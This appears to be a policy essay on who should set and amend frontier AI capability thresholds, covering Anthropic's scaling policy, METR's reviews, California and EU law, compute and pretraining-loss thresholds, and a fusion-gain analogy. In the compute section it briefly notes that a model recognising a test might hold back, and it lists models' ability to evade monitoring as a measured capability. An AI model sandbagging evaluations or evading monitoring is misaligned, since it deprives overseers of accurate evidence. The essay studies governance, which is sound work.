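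He also doubts that any frontier company would slow down by much because of such a policy, so he thinks a company loses little by admitting it. A company may still hold back by choice. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the idea that a company without a binding promise will always press ahead. But a pause in general release is narrower than the pause in training that the 2023 policy required, and a pause that the company's leaders wanted doesn't show whether they would follow a rule they disagreed with.

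The charge of having no commitment applies much more when the consequence of crossing a threshold is flexible than when the measurement is. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic made a written case for each model while still promising not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky would reply that this combination created the pressure to find models harmless. He is probably right, because the people making the case worked for the company that would have to pause if the case failed. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such cases and whether the cases are adequate.

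## The view that outsiders should hold the definition

A company is not bound by a fixed test it can replace or by a written argument it grades itself. People who want outsiders in charge say both problems arise because the company decides where the threshold is and whether a model has crossed it, even though it would bear the consequences of a crossing.

The argument for outside control applies even if developers act in good faith. A threshold that is too strict mostly hurts the developer, through delays and lost sales, while much of the harm from one that is too loose falls on people outside the company. Even sincere staff will therefore tend to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial pressure makes the risks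 worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

An outside regulator could also apply one threshold to every developer, which no single company can do. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals might not pause, and that reason would be much weaker if the same threshold applied to them.

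Supporters want to take three powers away from the developer: writing the threshold, judging whether a model has met it, and approving changes to it. A developer that keeps any one of these can undo much of the effect of giving up the other two. Suppose a model meets the threshold if its help gives a novice more than a 10% chance of building a weapon. If an outsider chose that figure but the developer judges the evidence, the developer can run a weak test and report 8%. If an outsider runs the test and reports 12%, a developer that controls amendments can raise the figure to 20%. A developer whose only power is to write the first version can set the figure at 50% from the start.

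### Who holds each power now

Developers write the thresholds, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the same arrangement under California's SB 53.

Developers also judge the evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

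The same two officers propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust with members who have no financial stake in the company, so it is the closest thing to an outsider in this process, but the policy gives it no veto over a new threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust therefore has more say over who comments on Anthropic's reasoning than over the wording of the thresholds.

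The Trust's power to request a review matters because the policy otherwise requires external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model falls short, no outsider has to check that decision unless the Trust requests a review.

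Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. An unannounced edit would break that promise. But the promise is part of the policy, so the board could amend it too.

### The terms on which METR has reviewed Anthropic

The policy sets fairly generous terms for a full external review. Reviewers would receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment in public. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of how Anthropic had treated them. They would also assess whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

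METR has written most of the published reviews so far. In a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found the evidence inadequate, although it agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to use the original. Readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

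The terms of METR's later work varied. The table compares METR's evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026); *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026); and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Published | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
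|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off the final text |
| 20 October | The internal version of the August Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

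METR agreed to the October review on the old terms, before Anthropic changed its approach, though the review came out afterward. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It wanted evaluators to close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems.

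Under the November terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, had carried a similar statement. Without such a statement, a reader might mistake a heavily cut review for a complete one. In November, METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

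METR saw far more in November than in October, but as a result readers saw less of the evidence for its conclusions. Anthropic said the omitted information could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

A British parliamentary committee has since asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, though she accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied that day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

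Anthropic can refuse METR or a committee without breaking its policy. Only a law could change that, and the laws passed so far mostly concern what developers must publish.

### What the law does to a silent edit

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, regulates changes to large developers' frameworks. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

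A developer that secretly loosened a threshold in its framework would therefore break the law after a month if the change was material. But the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material. A company that regards an edit as minor, as Anthropic did with its April 2026 edit to the automated-research threshold, may conclude that it doesn't have to justify the edit. And since the rule requires the new text and a reason, a company could comply without publishing a redline.

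The rule also covers only the framework, so it misses replaced tests and changes in the standard of evidence that don't alter the text. It may not fully cover even the best-known policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic writes that it handles SB 53's specific definitions in "separate compliance frameworks", so an edit to the policy is not necessarily an edit to the document that the law covers.

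Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, describes both states as requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. New York also adds an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Specialists there might notice if a developer changed a threshold, but developers still write the thresholds themselves.

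The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about edits. Companies can choose to sign it as one way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, including updates they consider minor, with the date, a version number, and how and why the text changed. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it or an update. The public may get less than the regulator, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories define their own risk tiers, subject to the code's general requirements, so a company could still set a weak threshold while documenting every change to it.

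These laws use numerical limits mostly to define which models or developers they cover. The limits are measured in training compute, which has both supporters and problems.

US federal action has been weaker. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that pledge does not stop them from editing their thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools allowed.

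### Amodei's five principles

At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would go much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes its five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release.
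- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace.

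Giving outsiders the power to block would transfer judgement to them in a way that no current arrangement does. If the law or an agency set the thresholds, developers would also no longer write or amend them. The change would be much smaller if the law required each company to set its own, as California's does.

The waiting period shows why it matters who writes the definition. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic's wait begins when it has trained a model that "advances the frontier", and for now Anthropic decides which models do. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

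Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Keeping state laws would preserve rules on material changes, such as California's, if a federal law had none. Liability could also help because a court might ask why a company had loosened a threshold before an accident, even if the change had followed every procedure.

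### A contract with an outside judge

OpenAI and Microsoft have tried giving an outsider one of the three powers. For years their partnership contained a clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights. The clause would have ended the companies' exclusive arrangement, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

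OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every word of this definition is open to dispute, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed in 2023 on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure, but it doesn't measure capability, because a fairly ordinary system might earn far more than a very capable one.

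In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This sensibly addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms, under which OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Willison (2026) read those words as the end of the AGI clause.

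The panel could judge a declaration of AGI but had no say over the contract. When the two companies preferred a fixed date to an argument about AGI, they could remove the declaration's consequence without asking the panel or agreeing on what AGI means. This was probably an improvement for a commercial deal, because both sides now know what OpenAI owes. A scaling policy is different because the people it protects are not parties to it. Microsoft would have noticed and resisted an edit that cost it money, but an AI company can loosen a threshold without the agreement of anyone outside it.

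### Access, expertise and independence

The common objection to outside control, that outsiders see only what the developer shows them, is mainly an argument against voluntary access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Bank supervisors also depend on information from the banks, which the law requires the banks to provide.

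Expertise is a harder problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public so the field can develop standards. If she is right, handing the decision to one evaluator mostly replaces one opaque judgement with another. But developers lack settled methods too, so her argument doesn't favour leaving the decision with them. Her argument also applies much less to amendments, because an outsider mostly needs both versions of the text to find out whether a company has loosened a threshold and given an honest reason.

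Some critics doubt that the outsiders are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Most importantly, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

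METR replies to part of this on its website, where it says that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is also some evidence of candour, because METR used it to disagree publicly with Anthropic about whether models had plausibly crossed a threshold. But candour does not give METR any authority, and Gyges seems to be right about that. If a company can dismiss its evaluator, the evaluator can still provide useful evidence but is only a weak check on the company.

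Anthropic's own June proposals contain a partial remedy. The Decoder, a news site, reports that they would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would have them rated and assigned so that companies could not choose lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Either system would be harder for a company to abandon.

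### Whether law would fix bad definitions in place

Legislators may know too little to write a good threshold, and a bad one may then be hard to remove. Amodei has made this argument about 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help people build biological weapons, but it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then, he argues, could easily have imposed pointless work while missing the danger. Anthropic's own placeholder tasks for autonomy were short-lived, which supports his argument.

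A law that regulates changes to definitions but not the definitions themselves, like California's, can't freeze a bad threshold, but it can't prevent one either. The other option is to let an agency keep the details current. In the full text of its June proposals, Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It also suggests that rulemaking could keep the guidance up to date, with procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule change and take comments before adopting it, which is slow but makes it very difficult to change a rule unnoticed.

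Delay does the most damage when a threshold doesn't cover a new danger and needs tightening. A law could let developers tighten their thresholds immediately and require outside approval only for loosening them, but someone would have to decide which edits count as loosening. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic specified that its automated-research threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down. That edit could be read as a clarification or as a loosening that makes the threshold harder to meet. At present, the company bound by the threshold decides which it is.

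## The view that policies should count training compute

Proponents of this view want rules to apply to a model because of its training compute, whatever its test scores. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, so a reader can tell whether an edit loosens it without knowing any biology. For example, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶ loosens it tenfold.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for counting training compute. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and more dangerous, that developers can measure compute early, and that outsiders can verify it. A company has to reserve chips for a large run, so it knows beforehand roughly how many operations the run will take. Testers can't measure a capability until a model exists, and by then someone could steal its weights.

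The count doesn't depend on elicitation either, and a model that recognises a test can't lower it by holding back.

The European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines on general-purpose models. One starts from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds), and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that. The run uses 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.5 million operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵.

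The other method starts from the model's design. For most language models, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) in use and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, this also comes to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with access to the company's records could therefore check one figure against the other.

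### The lines in current rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

The Commission uses a lower figure to help decide which models are general-purpose. It proposed 10²² operations in a working paper and settled on 10²³ in July 2025. The law firm Orrick set the two texts side by side in *EU Commission* (2025), which makes the tenfold increase easy to see. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the rules cover their models (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

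In the United States, the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, which set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The thresholds differed because the same number of operations can be more dangerous in one field than in another. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

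A scaling policy could use a training compute threshold to trigger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy came close to this by using effective compute to decide when to run tests.

### Which operations count

Even a count of operations needs a rule for which operations to include. PPC Land reported in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* that the Commission's guidelines require a developer to count all the computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

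Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, clearly counts toward training compute, as does fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also counts because it updates the parameters, although much of its compute goes into generating attempts that the training program then scores. SB 53's definition mentions both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. This is more contentious, since a developer can use a lot of compute to generate data that teach the model very little. But if the rule left it out, a developer could have a large model write excellent training data, train a smaller model on them, and report only the compute used to train the smaller model.

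It is harder to decide whether to count the runs a company abandons before one works. An abandoned run updates parameters that nobody will use, so the Commission's general rule seems to exclude it, yet the company may have learned from it how to train the finished model with fewer operations. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in designing a cap on the compute companies use to improve AI. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything a company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety, but would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. That approach suits a cap on a whole company better than a threshold for one model, because it is unclear which model's total should include the compute used in a failed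 experiment.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that this rule is difficult to apply when the original figure is unknown. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that they have seen institutions quickly change a model's capabilities with fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute.

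Developers can also improve a model without adding much to its counted training compute, such as by reusing an earlier model or letting the finished model reason longer about each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such techniques as possible loopholes and recommends ways for lawmakers to close them.

### One model on both sides of the line

Pretraining the model in the earlier calculation took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a larger model with a trillion parameters generated 10 trillion tokens of the first model's training data, that would add 2 × 10²⁵ operations, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The other figures in the table are also invented, but plausible for a model of this size.

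| Item | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Running total (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| One abandoned run | 1.5 | 12.0 |

SB 53's definition mentions the items in the first three rows but not synthetic data. By that count, the model took 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations and is not a frontier model. The EU also counts synthetic data, which raises the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, above California's line of 10²⁶. The model is above the EU's own line of 10²⁵ on either count. If California adopted the EU's counting rule, its law would cover this model without any change to the 10²⁶ figure.

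A wider boundary can make a rule less strict. Suppose another company modifies this model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than a third of the model's training compute without the synthetic data (8.5 × 10²⁵) but less than a third with it (10.5 × 10²⁵), so counting the synthetic data frees that company from a provider's duties.

Disputes like these are still much easier to settle than a dispute about "meaningful" help with a weapon. Once a regulator has published the list of items to count, two accountants with the same records should reach nearly the same total. Changing the counting rules can move a compute threshold even if the number stays the same, so a reader checking for changes has to compare both.

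### Whether compute tracks danger

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). By his figures, these models fall below the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties that come with releasing each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

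Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the number, though they probably can if they have the company's records.

He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the yearly gain at about sixfold. At the slower rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations three years later, and at the faster rate with under 5 × 10²³. More capable models can therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold each year, and comparing versions of the policy won't reveal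 this because its text hasn't changed.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made this criticism before the recent gains. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was a 2024 Llama model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. She thought governments that used compute at all should adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk.

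The kind of training also affects capability. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which a rule that counted only pretraining would leave out. Counting all training compute would include it, but would treat an operation spent on reinforcement learning as equal to one spent on pretraining, even though the two may add very different amounts to what a model can do.

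### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which takes better algorithms into account. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

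Loss can show progress that a count of training operations misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wasn't sure that loss was the right metric for pacing, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each operation.

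Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he doubts that loss can support a limit by itself. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. Developers can also change a model's loss by altering how they train it or format the test. A limit on loss might lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

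Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a loss limit. They note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", and that this model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They still think a limit would do some good and would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

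Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and others. These measures are much closer to what people fear than a count of operations. But testers have to elicit the first two, and somebody has to choose a baseline for the third, so his proposal brings back most of the difficulties that led people to count compute instead. OpenAI and Anthropic can't even compare their losses directly, only the slopes of their loss curves, because each measures loss on its own code.

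### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute an initial filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs, and should base that decision on later tests and risk assessments. On this view, it matters little that some models above the threshold are harmless, because their developers only have to run some tests.

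The reply is weaker when dangerous models fall below the line, since a filter is useful only if it catches nearly all of them. According to *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the state's expert advisers warned in 2025 that a fixed threshold could miss risky smaller models and burden harmless larger ones. The legislature then narrowed SB 53 to leave out models below the compute line. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a filter set at 10²⁶ now misses much of what it was meant to catch. The EU's line is ten times lower, and the Commission can still designate a model below it, so the reply defends the European rule much better than the Californian one.

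In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting a lower threshold that treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is probably right that 10²⁵ operations will become cheap, but a law can spare small companies without raising its compute threshold. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could combine a similar test with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

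Somebody also has to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The EU AI Act lets the Commission do this through a published legal act. California lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust one of the bill's definitions by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The state's technology department collects public comments on terms such as "frontier model", but it can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to pass. Nobody could change California's threshold unnoticed under that procedure, but it may well stay at 10²⁶ long after developers can build dangerous models with far less compute.

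## Which energy counts in fusion gain

Counting synthetic data can move an AI model across a compute threshold only if the model was already close to it. People who disagree about how to define AI thresholds disagree first about whether the choice of boundary, meaning what gets counted, decides the answer or only shifts it a little. Fusion is a good test because researchers have published the energies on both sides of each boundary. For one experiment in December 2022, the gain was about 170, 1.5, 0.01 or 0.004, depending on which energies the ratio counts.

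### Four gains and the losses between them

Most of these experiments fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compared decades of experiments and defined four gains to do so. The boundary moves further from the fuel with each row of the table.

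| Gain | What it divides | By what | Loss it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion energy | Energy the fuel absorbs | None |
| Target gain, also called scientific gain | Fusion energy | Energy delivered to the target or plasma | Energy that never reaches the fuel |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy | Electricity drawn | Waste in the lasers or heaters |
| Engineering gain | Electricity produced | Electricity needed to run the plant | Waste in turning heat into electricity |

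Target gain equals fuel gain times the fraction of delivered energy that the fuel absorbs. Wall-plug gain equals target gain times the driver efficiency, which is the fraction of electricity that the laser or heater turns into delivered energy.

Wurzel and Hsu estimate that only about 0.9% of the laser energy at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) ends up in the imploding fuel, because the lasers don't hit the fuel directly. They heat the inside of a small metal can called a hohlraum, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a capsule, and the recoil drives the fuel inward. In a magnetic machine, which heats its plasma with particle beams and radio waves, the fuel absorbs about 90% of the energy. Fuel gain and scientific gain are therefore nearly equal in magnetic machines, and magnetic fusion researchers often write "Q" for both. At NIF, the two differ by a factor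 of about a hundred.

Even a definition of "fuel gain" must specify which energy the fusion output is divided by. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) describes a shot in which about 1 MJ (megajoule) of laser light gives the imploding shell of fuel 15 to 20 kJ of kinetic energy. Roughly half of that heats the small central hot spot where fusion starts. If the shot releases 1 MJ of fusion energy, its gain is 1 relative to the laser energy (the target gain), 50 to 67 relative to the shell's energy, and at least 100 relative to the energy that heats the hot spot. Wurzel and Hsu define fuel gain using the shell's energy, but they note that laser researchers usually use the energy in the fuel just before ignition.

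### Engineering gain for a laser plant

The National Research Council's formula for engineering gain covers each step from the electricity the laser draws to the electricity the plant generates. If the laser draws 100 units of electricity and has a driver efficiency of 15%, it delivers 15 units of light. With a target gain of 150, that light produces 2,250 units of fusion energy. Most of this energy leaves as fast neutrons, which enter a surrounding blanket that contains lithium. Nuclear reactions there release extra heat, and this blanket amplification of about 1.1 raises the total to 2,475 units. A steam turbine converts about 40% of the heat into electricity, producing 990 units.

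The plant produces 990 units for every 100 it feeds to the laser, so its engineering gain is about 10. In general:

Engineering gain = driver efficiency × target gain × blanket amplification × thermal-to-electric efficiency

The Council defines engineering gain by all the power needed to run the plant, including auxiliary systems, but the formula counts only the electricity for the driver. Counting the power for pumps and cooling would lower the gain somewhat.

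Wurzel and Hsu define engineering gain as the electricity left for the grid divided by the electricity fed back, so their figure is one lower than the Council's. The plant above has 890 units left to sell, which makes its engineering gain 8.9 by their definition. (They also count the heat that the laser light itself leaves behind, which hardly matters at such a high target gain.) A plant that can only just power itself has an engineering gain of one under the Council's definition and zero under theirs. The difference is harmless at a gain of 10 but confusing near breakeven. The calculations below use the Council's definition.

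### The shot of December 2022

On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 MJ to a target, and fusion released 3.15 MJ. The lasers consumed roughly 300 MJ of electricity, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Breakeven Is a Science Breakthrough*. The table's fuel row assumes that the fuel absorbed 0.9% of the laser energy, which is typical. The last row is hypothetical because NIF has no turbine. It assumes that 40% of the heat is converted to electricity and that a blanket adds no heat.

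| Boundary | Energy in | Energy out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fuel | About 0.018 MJ absorbed | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | About 170 |
| The target | 2.05 MJ of laser light | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | 1.54 |
| The grid | About 300 MJ of electricity | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | 0.0105 |
| An imagined power plant | About 300 MJ of electricity | 1.26 MJ of electricity | 0.0042 |

The highest figure is about 40,000 times the lowest. NIF far exceeded breakeven at the first boundary and modestly exceeded it at the second. It fell short by a factor of nearly 100 at the third and about 240 at the fourth.

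Nearly all the drop between the second and third rows comes from the laser, which turned about 0.68% of its electricity into light on the target. With this laser and 40% conversion of fusion energy to electricity, engineering breakeven would need a target gain of 1 ÷ (0.0068 × 0.4), or nearly 370.

The laser accounts for part of this shortfall. NIF's designers chose an inefficient but cheap kind of laser in the 1990s, and they built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research. The Breakthrough Institute reports that modern lasers could be 10 to 20 times as efficient. With one of those, breakeven would need a target gain of only about 18 to 37, with no change in the physics of the capsule. This is a good reason to report target gain separately, since it shows how well the fusion part works regardless of the laser's efficiency.

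The Breakthrough Institute's article also shows how easily a gain can be mislabeled. It warns that a gain means little without its boundary, and it defines engineering gain as electricity out divided by electricity in. It then calls the 0.0105 an engineering gain, while noting that it leaves out the conversion to electricity. By the article's own definition, the figure should be less than half as large. A careful reader can work this out because the article gives all the energies, but couldn't do so from "engineering gain: 1%" alone.

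NIF has since reached a target gain of 4.13, producing 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light on 7 April 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The shot repeated an earlier design that had reached a gain of 2.4, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. In March 2026 the laboratory still gave 8.6 MJ as the record. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced the facility to limit its laser energy temporarily.

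If the lasers again drew about 300 MJ, the ratio to grid electricity rose to about 0.029 and the imagined plant's engineering gain to about 0.011. So the gain grew about 2.7 times at the target, at the grid and in the imagined plant. The choice of boundary matters little for measuring progress, as long as everyone keeps to the same one, because its fixed losses cancel out. But it greatly affects whether an experiment counts as having passed a particular value, such as one, and applying a threshold always means deciding whether a value has been passed.

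### JET's two figures for one pulse

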